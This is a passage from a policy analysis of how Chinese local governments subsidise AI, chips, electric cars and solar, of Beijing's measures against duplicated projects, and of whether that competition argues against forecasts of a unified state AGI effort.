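The figure for electric cars is an estimate by Scott Kennedy of CSIS. Most of it is rebates and tax exemptions for buyers, so it doesn't measure what localities spent to win factories. Still, BYD became one of the world's largest makers of electric cars, and China overtook Japan as the largest car exporter in 2023. Local support helped some of the survivors. In 2020, when the car maker Nio was running out of money, investors led by the city of Hefei agreed to put in 7 billion yuan, and the company recovered. WM Motor also had state investors from several places, but it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2023. The consultancy AlixPartners predicted in 2025 that only about 15 of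 the 129 brands would be financially viable by 2030.

The solar industry shows how local governments can delay a shake-out. When LDK, a panel maker in the small city of Xinyu, could not repay a loan in 2012, the city's legislature agreed to cover the shortfall from the public budget. LDK collapsed anyway. Suntech had been the world's largest panel maker, but its main subsidiary, in Wuxi, went bankrupt in 2013. The industry as a whole flourished, and by 2022 China had more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of production. Buyers around the world gained from cheap panels, while many of the investors and localities that had paid for the factories lost money. After the industry consolidated, manufacturers overbuilt again, and the largest were making heavy losses by 2024.

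The most spectacular failure was in chips. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) started in 2017 with a plan to invest about 128 billion yuan and make chips almost as advanced as the world's best. Its founders had no record of making chips, but they recruited Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, and bought an advanced lithography machine, which the company soon used as collateral for a bank loan. In July 2020 the district government warned that the project was short of money. It later took over HSMC, which told its remaining staff to leave in early 2021, having never produced a commercial chip.

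Dongxihu, the Wuhan district that backed HSMC, had reported 15.3 billion yuan of investment in the project by the end of 2019. Not all of that was public money, but it is more than ten times the combined compute voucher budgets of Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Beijing E-Town. Five other chip projects worth at least 10 billion yuan each also stalled in various provinces at around the same time. Yet Wuhan also has YMTC, one of China's most successful memory chip makers, which received money from the province and the national chip fund. YMTC grew out of an existing chip company with experienced engineers. Local money could help a company of that kind grow faster, but it could not create one from nothing in Dongxihu.

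### Which industry AI resembles

Electric cars, the most favorable precedent for local competition, are a poor guide to frontier AI because a finished AI model can be copied at almost no cost. If ten cities each spend 1 billion yuan on a factory that makes 100,000 cars a year, China gets a million cars a year. If they each spend that much training nearly identical AI models instead, China gets little more than it would from one. The other nine are useful only if their developers try something different or if competition forces prices down.

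Chip manufacturing is a closer match for frontier training, because both need a very large investment before there is anything to sell and depend on a few people with rare experience. A district that decided to build its own frontier laboratory could easily repeat HSMC's mistakes. However, knowledge spreads more easily in AI, because rivals can download many of the best Chinese models for free, which they cannot do with SMIC's manufacturing process.

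Free models should make weak laboratories give up sooner than weak car makers did. The start-up 01.AI, for example, launched in 2023 and had stopped training the largest models by early 2025. A city also has less reason to help pay for training an openly released model, since companies everywhere can use it. A city could still keep a failing laboratory alive, as Xinyu tried to do with LDK, but a laboratory whose models are worse than the free ones will have trouble finding customers at any price.

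Electric cars are a better guide to companies that build products on existing AI models. Many such companies can enter cheaply, customers can choose between them, and a failure costs one locality a limited amount. Data centres are more like solar factories, because a glut lowers prices for everyone. But buyers could install surplus solar panels almost anywhere, while many of the idle local data centres are of little use to leading developers.

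## How the central government has tried to stop duplication

Since July 2025, China's leaders have repeatedly told local governments to stop copying one another's technology projects. They have also tightened the legal review of local policies, banned some inducements to companies and tried to control where data centres go. A change of course by local governments would be good evidence that Beijing can control their spending, but so far the results have depended heavily on who enforces the measures.

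### Warnings from the leadership

Xi Jinping gave the best-known warning at a meeting on urban development in July 2025. He complained that local governments kept proposing the same few kinds of project (AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles) and asked whether every province should be developing them. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) notes that the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, put the remarks on its front page. The quoted remarks do not name a province that should stop, so each province could assume that Xi meant the others.

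On 29 August, the same week the AI Plus plan came out, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC promised to avoid disorderly competition and a "follow-the-crowd" approach, Fortune reported. Provinces were to build on their own strengths and complement one another. Zhang did not say which part of the AI industry had too much investment. At the same briefing, the NDRC promised more support for private companies to produce more "dark horses", probably meaning start-ups like DeepSeek. Local officials could therefore have cited the briefing to justify either cutting an AI programme or starting one.

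*China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership* (Li, 2025) reports that He Lifeng told provincial governments in November to stop duplicating high-tech projects. Li takes the warning as a sign that Beijing thought uncoordinated competition was harming its drive for technological self-reliance, which would make duplication a strategic problem as well as a waste of money.

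In 2026 the leadership put more effort into rules. The Five-Year Plan released in March has one chapter on the supply of computing, algorithms and data, and another on unifying the national market. In May the State Council called for removing both open and hidden barriers between regions, according to a Xinhua report. A hidden barrier might be a public tender with requirements that only a local company can meet.

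### Fair competition review

Fair competition review is a legal check on government policies before they take effect. The State Council introduced it in 2016 and strengthened it with a regulation that came into force in August 2024.

When a city wants to subsidise AI companies, the department that drafts the policy first checks it against the regulation. If the city government will issue the policy, the city's market regulation bureau also reviews it. Unless a law or the State Council allows it, the policy must not give particular companies tax breaks or selective subsidies, make buyers use designated suppliers, or shut out companies from elsewhere.

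These rules leave plenty of room for AI subsidies. A voucher for any company that meets published conditions does not obviously favour a particular one. The regulation also exempts policies that promote technological progress, if no alternative would restrict competition less and the policy has a reasonable time limit. Hangzhou's and Wenzhou's AI measures, for example, run only to 2027. Conditions about location are more likely to break the rules. Zhuhai's proposed requirement that companies buy through the city's own platform looks harder to defend than its subsidy.

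The review also covers only how a policy treats different companies, so a policy can pass even if the next city is already paying for the same thing. Ten cities could build identical AI parks and all comply if each offered space to every company on equal terms.

In the first half of 2026, the market regulator's national and local offices reviewed more than 30,000 draft measures and had more than 6,600 of them changed, according to figures from the regulator's 7 August briefing published in the Beijing News's *公平竞争审查专项行动成绩单* (2026). Yicai's report on the same briefing puts the share changed at 22.05%. 钛媒体's *公平竞争审查制度实施十年，全国累计审查政策措施188万件* reports that officials reviewed 1.88 million measures in the system's first ten years and repealed or revised 123,000, or about 6.5%. The two rates may cover different kinds of document. If they are comparable, either reviewers have become stricter or localities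 are writing worse drafts.

The regulator did not break down its figures by industry, so it is unclear how many of the 6,600 drafts concerned AI. Xinhua's *落实公平竞争审查制度 市场监管总局公布十大案例* (2026) describes five of the ten model cases that the regulator published in August. All five are about how to organise reviews, including one on Zhejiang's use of AI to check policies, and none is about a subsidy for AI. A researcher could learn more by comparing the drafts that cities publish for comment with the final versions. If Zhuhai's platform requirement were missing from the final version, for example, a review might be the reason.

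The penalties are mild. In the same six months, local regulators had more than 3,500 existing documents repealed or amended, but summoned the departments responsible only 51 times. They also opened 45 cases against government bodies for restricting competition by abusing their power, and closed 37, according to Economic Daily's *全国统一大市场建设取得积极进展* (2026). Hunan's regulators checked more than 3,000 existing documents and had 205 corrected.

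In July the regulator announced spot checks that would focus on unlawful local fiscal rewards and places with many violations. Yicai's *市场监管总局将开展公平竞争审查抽查* (2026) reports that governments that fail to correct their documents face a summons or public exposure. A mayor who expects an AI company to pay taxes for many years might accept that risk.

A deeper weakness, according to DiPippo and colleagues, is that local governments still run the review. A city's market regulation bureau answers to the city government, so its staff may have to object to a subsidy that their mayor wants. DiPippo and colleagues argue that Beijing would have to bring these bureaus under direct central control to enforce the rules more strictly.

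### Tax refunds and the new lists

Beijing has been trying for much longer to stop localities from refunding taxes to attract companies. Suppose a factory's VAT brings its city 6.5 million yuan a year, and another city offers to refund 3 million of that if the factory moves there. The new city gains 3.5 million yuan, the old one loses 6.5 million, and the two cities together lose 3 million.

In December 2014 the State Council ordered a nationwide clean-up of tax refunds and of cash rewards tied to tax payments. It suspended the clean-up in May 2015 and allowed localities to honour agreements already signed with companies. Beijing therefore had the authority to issue the order but was unwilling to accept the disruption of enforcing it while economic growth was slowing.

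The latest attempt is more specific. In March 2026 the State Council announced that it would draw up a "negative list" of subsidies that local governments may not offer. By December three lists were in force, according to China Central Television's *全国统一大市场建设向纵深推进* (2026). They cover typical violations of fair competition, prohibited tax refunds and fiscal rewards, and what local governments may and may not do to attract investment. Explicit lists should be easier to enforce than general principles, because a company or a rival city can point to the exact item an offer violates.

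For AI, the effect of the lists depends largely on how they treat compute vouchers. A voucher is not a tax refund, since its value depends on a company's computing bill rather than the tax it pays. A city that can no longer refund taxes may therefore offer vouchers instead, so banning refunds could change how localities compete without reducing the competition between them.

China Central Television reports that localities now compete less on tax breaks and more on whether their industries can supply or buy from the companies they want to attract. In Chengdu, it says, districts used to hide possible investments from one another, and projects often ended up in places that did not suit them. The city now has a system for transferring projects between districts and industrial parks. State television has an interest in reporting success, but the idea is sensible because it could end bidding wars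 between Chengdu's districts. It would not stop Chengdu from bidding against other cities, such as Chongqing.

### The unified national market

Fair competition review is part of a programme Beijing launched in 2022 to build a unified national market. The programme aims to apply the same rules on property rights, market access and supervision across China, and to remove local protection. This could reduce duplication indirectly. If a company from Hangzhou can sell to hospitals in every province on equal terms, weaker local competitors lose the protected customers that kept them in business, and their cities have less reason to create more companies like them.

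DiPippo and colleagues argue that the programme's common standards and purchasing rules also give Beijing more power over local investment, and could help it merge or close duplicate projects in strategic industries. The programme can therefore support both freer markets and tighter central planning, although these aims may conflict when customers want a project that planners consider redundant.

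On 23 June 2026, an NDRC official presented a State Council report on the programme to the standing committee of the national legislature. The report said the basic framework was in place, according to Xinhua's *China establishes basic framework for unified national market* (2026). The government had cut its list of market access restrictions from 117 items in 2022 to 106 in 2025 and set up a national platform for market regulation and enforcement.

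The next day, legislators questioned ministers about the remaining obstacles. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing called for faster work on a dedicated regulation, and for changes to statistics, taxation and how officials' performance is assessed (Xinhua's *China vows solid efforts to build unified national market* (2026)). These changes could matter more for AI than another prohibition. If more of the local share of VAT went to the places where customers live, for example, cities would gain less from taking a company from a neighbour.

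The regulation has moved slowly. The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, called for it in the summer (Economic Daily's *全国统一大市场制度体系不断完善*, 2026). On 16 September the justice ministry said it had written a first draft after collecting complaints and proposals from more than 150 organisations, according to National Business Daily's *司法部：全国统一大市场建设条例正在研究起草* (2026). The ministry consulted every provincial government, so the governments the regulation would restrain have had a chance to influence it. In late October the NDRC was still promising the regulation, along with the changes to statistics, taxes and assessment (Hualong's *构建适配统一大市场的财税制度*, 2026).

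The programme has produced results in other industries. By the end of June, provinces had abolished more than 7,400 local technical standards. Shanghai and three neighbouring provinces agreed to accept one another's inspections of water and gas meters, which halved the average delivery time. The programme will be harder to carry out in AI, because more mayors have staked their reputations on it. The reform closest to AI so far is a national system for registering rights over data, which should make it easier for a developer to buy training data from another province.

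### The campaign against involution

The campaign against involution overlaps with the push for a unified market but focuses more on price wars and excess capacity. According to the US-China Business Council's *China's Industrial Policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the market regulator has made curbing involution a priority in its work on monopolies, prices and fair competition. The justice ministry has put local protectionism and unauthorised subsidies on its agenda for new rules. DiPippo and colleagues describe other measures, including faster payment of suppliers, stricter quality standards and easier ways for unprofitable companies to close.

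The central government has issued warnings about AI, but its best-known enforcement has been in other industries. China Central Television names cars and solar panels as the main targets in 2026. Manufacturers in those industries have been selling at a loss because they can make far more than customers will buy. AI developers also undercut one another, but the leadership probably has less reason to intervene, because demand for computing is growing quickly and low prices help Beijing spread AI through the economy.

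Beijing can enforce the campaign much more easily when it controls the money. The finance ministry cancelled export tax rebates for solar products and began phasing them out for batteries without needing local officials' cooperation. Beijing cannot end compute vouchers in the same way, because cities and districts pay for them from their own budgets.

### Where data centres can go

Data centres are easier to control than vouchers because they need land, electricity and official approval. Since late 2021, central policy has been that large new data centres should normally go in designated national hubs, and that localities should not offer land or tax concessions for those built elsewhere.

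The Five-Year Plan continues this policy with some flexibility. The text printed by 湖北日报 (2026) calls for faster construction in the national hubs and allows other suitable places to develop computing "moderately" for uses that need a quick response. Many manufacturing cities could use this exception, since factory robots and inspection cameras often need quick responses. Towns and counties have kept announcing data centres. The plan also encourages governments to rent computing or buy it as a service, which would let a city support local companies without building anything. For very large AI clusters, it calls only for a study of whether and how to build them.

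Beijing has also made approvals harder to get. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the NDRC had begun a nationwide assessment of data centres, was requiring new projects to have an electricity contract and a minimum rate of use, and had barred local governments from taking part in small data centres. Reuters found more than 100 cancelled projects in government documents from the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. These cancellations are the strongest evidence that Beijing can stop local AI projects, although some of the projects had probably run out of money or customers before the NDRC became involved.

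### The national computing network

The siting rules are part of a larger plan to treat the country's computing as a single system. In February 2022 the central government launched "East Data, West Computing", under which data centres in western China, where land and power are cheaper, would serve customers in the east. It chose eight hubs, including some in the east for work that needs faster responses. Later plans added platforms for selling computing across provincial borders and connections between the hubs.

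In April 2026 the leadership made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks. The others are for water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). By then or soon afterwards, China had built more than 70 data routes between the hubs and other important regions, and the authorities had approved 17 regional nodes to connect local computing to the network.

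The network can reduce duplication by giving localities an alternative to building. A company in Shanghai that needs to process a large batch of images overnight can send the work to Guizhou, so Shanghai needs fewer machines of its own. The network also gives localities a reason to follow the siting policy, because a well-connected data centre can sell to customers anywhere instead of depending on local demand. But it can do little for centres that bought unpopular chips, because better connections do not make those chips more useful.

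Construction has not slowed under central coordination. China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled on paper in the year to June 2026, while the network was expanding. Cities may also compete for a place in the network. In September a National Business Daily headline described the single national network as the start of a new round of cities competing for position. If cities build data centres in the hope of becoming nodes, the network could encourage the duplication it is meant to prevent.

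### Sharing AI systems within government

The clearest instruction against duplication concerns AI that governments buy for their own work, such as chatbots that answer residents' questions or tools that draft documents. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the NDRC issued the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which give each level of government a different role:

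- Provinces can set up computing and AI models centrally and provide them to the governments below them.
- Cities follow their province's common requirements.
- Counties and lower governments should in principle use the systems of the governments above them and not build their own.

Provinces also have to create a shared platform and keep a single record of the computing, models and data available on it. For common tasks, departments should use commercial models that have completed the national filing process. The guidelines warn officials against redundant construction and against pursuing technological leadership for its own sake.

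If every county and district obeyed the central government, China might need a few dozen government AI systems instead of up to 2,800. This would save money on work that is much the same everywhere, such as answering questions about permits. Fewer local governments would try to develop better tools independently, although counties could still try new uses on the shared systems.

The guidelines are officially a "basic reference", and the words "in principle" leave room for exceptions. They also apply only to government work, so a county that follows them can still build a data centre for companies or subsidise an AI start-up. The division of roles does not stop all 31 provinces from building similar platforms.

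### What localities did after the warnings

Local governments have continued to announce new AI support after each major warning. The table matches some of the central government's actions with local ones that followed within a few months.

| Central action | Local actions that followed |
|---|---|
| July 2025: Xi asks whether every province should develop AI and computing | Shanghai sets aside 1 billion yuan for vouchers in late July, and Wenzhou adds vouchers a month later |
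| August 2025: the NDRC promises to avoid follow-the-crowd development | Pudong and Hangzhou's Future Sci-Tech City each open an AI park in September |
| November 2025: He Lifeng warns provinces about duplication | Chongqing offers 500,000 yuan for a first filing in December, and Pudong raises its target for AI companies in January |
| March 2026: the State Council announces a negative list for subsidies | Hangzhou plans 1 billion yuan of AI service vouchers in June |
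| June 2026: the State Council reports on the unified market | Beijing E-Town advertises model subsidies of up to 65%, and Chongqing sends its districts a new AI plan, both in July |

Six districts rushed to support OpenClaw in March 2026, at about the same time as the State Council announced its negative list.

Some local subsidies that appear to defy the central government are consistent with its advice. The NDRC told provinces to build on their strengths, and Shanghai, Hangzhou and Beijing are among China's strongest places for AI. Officials may also have planned a policy for months before a warning, so we can infer little about Shanghai's response to Xi's remarks from a measure that appeared eleven days after the People's Daily published them.

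Wenzhou is a better test because it is a manufacturing city. Even there, officials could argue that vouchers help factories adopt AI, which the State Council had asked every region to promote. Beijing has been telling localities to support AI and to avoid doing what everyone else does, and a mayor can more easily prove that the city has supported AI than that it has avoided duplication.

The warnings may still have prevented some projects. Most prefecture-level cities did not name AI in their plans for 2026 to 2030, but without a comparable figure from before the warnings, it is impossible to tell how many dropped AI in response. Subsidies to listed companies have also fallen, but the decline began well before Xi's remarks, so a shortage of money explains the timing better than obedience does.

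### Stronger central power, local enforcement

DiPippo and colleagues find that Xi has centralised economic policy considerably. Reforms in 2018 turned several temporary Party groups into permanent commissions with their own offices, and reforms in 2023 added commissions for finance and for science and technology. Xi also strengthened the bodies that audit and discipline officials. These changes have given Beijing more control over priorities, finance and data.

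Local agencies still carry out most policy. Local planning commissions, industry departments and market regulation bureaus answer mainly to the government of their own province or city. DiPippo and colleagues call the results so far "mixed" and cite the unified national market as an area where local protection persists.

Promotions may still depend mainly on economic growth, despite Xi's attempts to judge officials by other measures. Su and Tao's results cast doubt on this for provincial leaders, though it may be true of county officials. Some of the new measures could increase duplication, because judging officials by the growth of advanced industries would give mayors another reason to build AI parks.

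More central power does not necessarily reduce copying. Luo and colleagues found that localities now follow central policies more closely, so local plans may become more similar if a stronger central government keeps AI on its list of favoured industries. It could avoid this by assigning different roles to different places, but that would disappoint most of them.

DiPippo and colleagues add that Beijing may not want to end duplication entirely, because local competition also helped Chinese companies grow quickly and cut their costs. Tighter control could remove both the waste and the competitive pressure. This may be one reason the leadership has often criticised duplication in AI without banning the main subsidies.

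The central government has been most effective where it controls something a project needs, such as approval for a data centre, and less effective where it relies on local officials to restrain their own government's spending. Almost all of its instruments are for stopping or sharing projects, and they do not redirect the money saved to other regions. If Wenzhou cancelled its vouchers, for example, the money would stay in the budgets of Wenzhou and its districts rather than go to a laboratory in Beijing.

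## Does local competition count against forecasts of a unified AGI effort?

Analysts using the same subsidies, plans and company filings disagree about whether China is heading towards a single state-directed AGI project. Some describe a market that Beijing supports but does not run, while others describe a state programme in which private companies do much of the work. Both groups mostly describe China as it is now, whereas forecasters such as Kokotajlo and his co-authors predict what it will do under pressure.

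### A contest without a central plan

Qian calls China's AI industry a "free-for-all", partly because of what the leading developers build. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have described AGI as a long-term aim, but most other leading developers have filed products with an obvious market. Alibaba has put AI into its shopping, food delivery and office apps, and the four largest internet companies all offer virtual presenters, which she links to livestreamed sales. A central plan for AGI would presumably have led to less overlap and more work on large general-purpose models.

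But a company can sell virtual presenters and pursue AGI at the same time. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The registry covers only public services, so it is poor evidence about such ambitions.

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls the enterprises' part "managed pluralism". The state plans power stations and data centres together, steers the supply of trained people, and guarantees Chinese chipmakers some customers. Companies then compete using what the state has provided. On this view, Beijing has chosen competition as a method, so a unified effort would mean giving up something it thinks is working.

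The word "managed" also suggests that Beijing could override local competition. A government that controls electricity, land and much of the demand for chips could favour one company over the rest without first persuading every mayor. Yu's account explains why Beijing might not want a unified effort, but is less convincing on why it could not have one.

Other writers doubt that AGI is Beijing's goal. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a US–China race to AGI misleading and says China puts long-term development first. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes developers' priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on the industry. If a chip shortage is one of those constraints,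 the priorities could change when chips become plentiful.

### A state project already under way

Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that AGI is a top priority of an increasingly centralised planning system. He traces this priority from the 2017 plan, which included general AI theory in its definition of new-generation AI, through a Politburo session in 2018 to another in April 2025, where Xi urged his colleagues to seize the advantage. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state supplies computing, research money and standards, and companies turn breakthroughs into products. Johnson therefore sees practical uses as supporting the pursuit of AGI rather than competing with it, because they fund frontier research and give it political support.

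But much of his evidence is local. The city of Beijing and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Inner Mongolia held an AGI competition in 2023 that drew more than 120 companies. Anhui co-hosted another with more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners that moved to the province, which looks a lot like ordinary investment promotion.

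Even if Johnson is right about the goal, that doesn't mean China will pursue it through one organisation. He describes Alibaba and ByteDance as carrying the work forward, and they are still rivals. He predicted more detailed computing targets in the short run, and MIIT's goal of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 fits that prediction, but many competing owners can together meet a national target.

A project in Wuhan is better evidence of state-backed work towards AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes tests there of "embodied" AI, which learns by interacting with its surroundings, and plans for a nationwide rollout. The participants include Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that the embodied approach began with scientists and is gaining influence among top policymakers.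 If Beijing did decide to race to AGI, the effort might use robots and test sites in many cities, and Beijing would then want local governments to take part.

### Positions in between

Bartley expects central control to vary by technology. Localities have more freedom where growth and markets matter most. When the leadership considers a technology strategically vital, and especially when foreign governments cut off supplies, the Party takes control and makes companies and researchers follow its priorities.

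Bartley's main example is semiconductors. Beijing wanted China to meet 70% of its semiconductor needs by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30%. Bartley takes this as a sign that industry and local subsidies could not reach the target alone. But the central government had set the target and paid for much of the work, so the failure is partly its own. The example supports his claim that foreign restrictions lead to more central control, but not his claim that this control works.

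His argument also implies that China would centralise work on chips before work on models, because it cannot buy the best chips freely, while Chinese companies can already build good models.

An American Affairs essay describes the central government's "orchestration" of AI development through provincial competition. It identifies three Chinese views of AI's future: some developers expect to reach AGI by scaling up language models, others think AI must learn through robots and other machines, and a third group sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. The essay argues that the central government has not chosen among these views and is letting localities and companies try several paths. If so, the competition could end once Beijing chooses one.

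"Orchestration" may overstate Beijing's role. According to the same essay, provinces with useful specialities, such as Guizhou, found them without instructions, because of their resources and existing industries. Still, if the leadership is undecided, supporting several approaches is a sensible way to find out which one works.

### What forecasters could reply

Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not appear to have answered these arguments in print, but their scenario suggests a reply. In it, companies compete until the General Secretary decides that China is falling behind and unifies them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, similarly predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the Party would make extraordinary efforts once its leaders recognised the importance of AGI. Neither forecast requires local governments to be cooperating today.

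A calculation with invented numbers shows how little local competition should change such a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a unified effort a 20% chance. Chinese localities compete in many industries, so the forecaster would expect to see today's subsidy races with a probability of 95% if no unified effort is coming and 80% if one is. After seeing the races, the forecaster should lower the estimate to

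0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Competition between local governments changes the forecast only slightly, because it is likely whether or not a unified effort is coming. Mergers of leading laboratories would be much stronger evidence, since they would be far more likely if a unified effort were coming.

### Local waste and a privately funded frontier

The leading laboratories do not depend on the money that cities may be wasting. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports a further round of nearly $16 billion in October. The two rounds total roughly 160 billion yuan, about 110 times the combined yearly computing voucher budgets of Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Beijing E-Town.

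Local waste is therefore weak evidence of how strong China's frontier laboratories are or whether Beijing could unite them. Closing duplicate AI parks would save money, but Alibaba and DeepSeek would still be separate companies. Private investors fund much of the frontier work, and founders control some of the laboratories. These facts are better evidence against a unified effort than local competition in cities such as Wenzhou.

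The separation is incomplete. The October investors included powerful state-backed institutions as well as technology companies, so governments may gain more influence over frontier AI by buying shares than they had through vouchers.

### What a crisis could change

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer warns that relying on ambitious local governments could produce a lot of waste, but he also describes the ability to shift resources quickly as the regime's greatest strength in recent decades. Past emergencies support his view of that strength, including the ability to redirect local money, where Beijing has looked weakest in AI.

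After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the State Council paired richer provinces with damaged counties and told each province to contribute at least 1% of its previous year's revenue annually for three years. Local governments collected about 12 trillion yuan in general budget revenue in 2024, so a 1% levy on all of them would raise about 120 billion yuan a year, close to Alibaba's planned yearly spending on cloud and AI. Beijing could redirect a useful amount of local money if it treated AGI as an emergency.

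Money would not solve the shortage of advanced chips, though. Donors to Sichuan could see the schools and roads they had paid for and knew when their obligation would end, whereas an AGI project might ask Shanghai to contribute for years to a laboratory that had just taken the city's best researchers.

Beijing can also mobilise in an emergency by bringing in more producers, without merging companies. In February 2020, China's output of face masks rose about twelvefold, to 116 million a day, as many companies started making them. Masks, however, are easy to make in many places at once, unlike a frontier AI model.

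Beijing's response to ChatGPT is a closer precedent. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that policy has swung between control and growth as the leadership's view of China's technology and economy has changed. After ChatGPT appeared and the economy slowed, policy shifted towards growth and gave private developers more room. In *AI 2027*, fear of falling behind instead leads to nationalisation. A single episode cannot rule that out, particularly if the next shock is military, but forecasters need to explain why Beijing would respond differently.

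### How few companies and sites a project needs

A unified effort would not need the support of all 31 provinces, because most of the best-known developers are in four cities: ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu in Beijing; Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou; Tencent in Shenzhen; and MiniMax in Shanghai. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026), a War on the Rocks article on involution, places the entire frontier industry within a two-hour flight, though Beijing to Shenzhen takes longer. Lin also notes that the central government has the legal power to compel companies to follow its orders.

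The computing is concentrated too. If market shares reflect capacity, the telecoms companies and the large technology companies have about 53% of the computing inside China. Beijing could then gather half of the domestic total, as *AI 2027* requires, without taking any machines from city-owned platforms. Half is about 900,000 H100 equivalents. That many actual H100s would need roughly 1.3 gigawatts, including cooling, which is about what data centres in Ulanqab had online in 2025. Less efficient Chinese chips would need more power.

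Computing abroad is a bigger problem for a state project. More than a third of the computing available to Chinese companies is in other countries, and Beijing cannot order those machines moved to China. If it nationalised the companies renting them, Washington would have a strong reason to press the host countries to end the contracts. Nationalisation could leave China's leading researchers with less computing than they have now, at least until Chinese factories made up the loss.

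For these reasons, hundreds of wasteful local projects could continue alongside a central AGI project. The main obstacles to a central project are at the companies and in the foreign data centres they use.

### Who would resist a merger

Some local governments own stakes in the companies that the central government would be merging. In March 2025, investors owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to put a combined 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, although the company is based in Beijing. In a merger, these investors would ask for compensation, a share of the new project, or an office in their city. Zhipu and MiniMax have also listed in Hong Kong, so a takeover would affect outside shareholders and be hard to carry out quietly.

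Minority stakes do not let cities block a merger, and the Party can replace a mayor who refuses to cooperate. But local governments have delayed consolidation before. In 2010 China's ten largest steelmakers produced 48.6% of its steel, and Beijing wanted to raise their share to about 60% by 2015. Instead, their share fell to 34.2% as smaller mills kept growing, often with protection from local governments that needed their taxes and jobs. Anhui and Shanxi later gave up control without resisting. In 2019 and 2020 each province agreed to transfer 51% of its main steel group, free of charge, to Baowu, a company owned by the central government.

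AI laboratories should be easier to merge than steel mills because they employ far fewer people, and moving them would not leave a whole town out of work. But even a two-year delay would be serious in a forecast in which AI improves dramatically within months.

Debt could make some localities support a central project. A city that borrowed to build a data centre and cannot find customers would be glad to rent it to the state or sell it. Places with successful companies would probably oppose the project most. Hangzhou, for example, would lose prestige and future tax revenue if DeepSeek moved away.

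Founders have at least as much to lose. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the June funding round himself and repeatedly told investors that he was still committed to AGI. Liang might welcome the computing that a state project could offer, but he has just worked hard to keep control of his company.

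### Earlier programmes that brought people together

The best-known Chinese precedent for a unified AGI effort is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. In 1962 the leadership set up a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai to coordinate the nuclear work. By the usual official count, the atomic bomb alone involved 26 ministries and similar bodies, 20 provinces, and more than 900 factories, research institutes and universities. Scientists moved to remote sites on state orders, and the physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years.

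The programme shows that China can sustain a scientific priority through severe hardship, including famine and the withdrawal of Soviet help, and that a central project can include many localities. However, the state already employed nearly all the scientists and owned the factories, so it did not need to buy out rival companies. The designers also knew that an atomic bomb was possible and roughly what would count as success. AGI has no agreed test, and its developers rely on paying customers for money and information about how their models perform.

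Recent work on chipmaking is closer to what *AI 2027* describes. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is needed to make the most advanced chips economically. Huawei was coordinating a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and one of Xi's close allies supervised the programme. The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

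Shenzhen's state investors have helped with this wider effort by backing several chip and equipment companies linked to Huawei. The city and Beijing seem to want the same thing here, since success would strengthen both China's chip supply and Shenzhen's largest technology company.

| | Bombs and satellite | Huawei-centred chip work | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main participants | State institutes, factories and the military | Huawei, state institutes and equipment companies | Competing private companies, with some state laboratories |
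| Foreign supply | Soviet help ended around 1960 | Export controls block the best machines | Best chips restricted, but companies can rent some abroad |
| Commercial customers | None | Few until the equipment works | Hundreds of millions of users and many companies |
| Target | Known to be possible | Known to be possible | No agreed definition or route |
| Role of localities | Supplied sites, factories and staff | Shenzhen invests in companies involved | Many compete for the same companies |

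Beijing combined the work on lithography because China could not buy the machines and no single Chinese company could easily build one. It did not merge the AI chip designers. Yu lists Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and Alibaba among the beneficiaries of state support, and they still compete. This precedent suggests a joint project on a specific bottleneck. Before Beijing combined the work on AI models in the same way, the private laboratories would probably have to run short of money or chips, or fall so far behind that competition no longer seemed useful.

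### Signs of consolidation by December 2026

Beijing has taken more control over which chips companies buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. These orders show that Beijing can change the purchasing plans of even the largest private companies. But they direct buyers towards Chinese brands, and the chips still go to many owners. A unified effort would need orders that sent most of the chips to one project.

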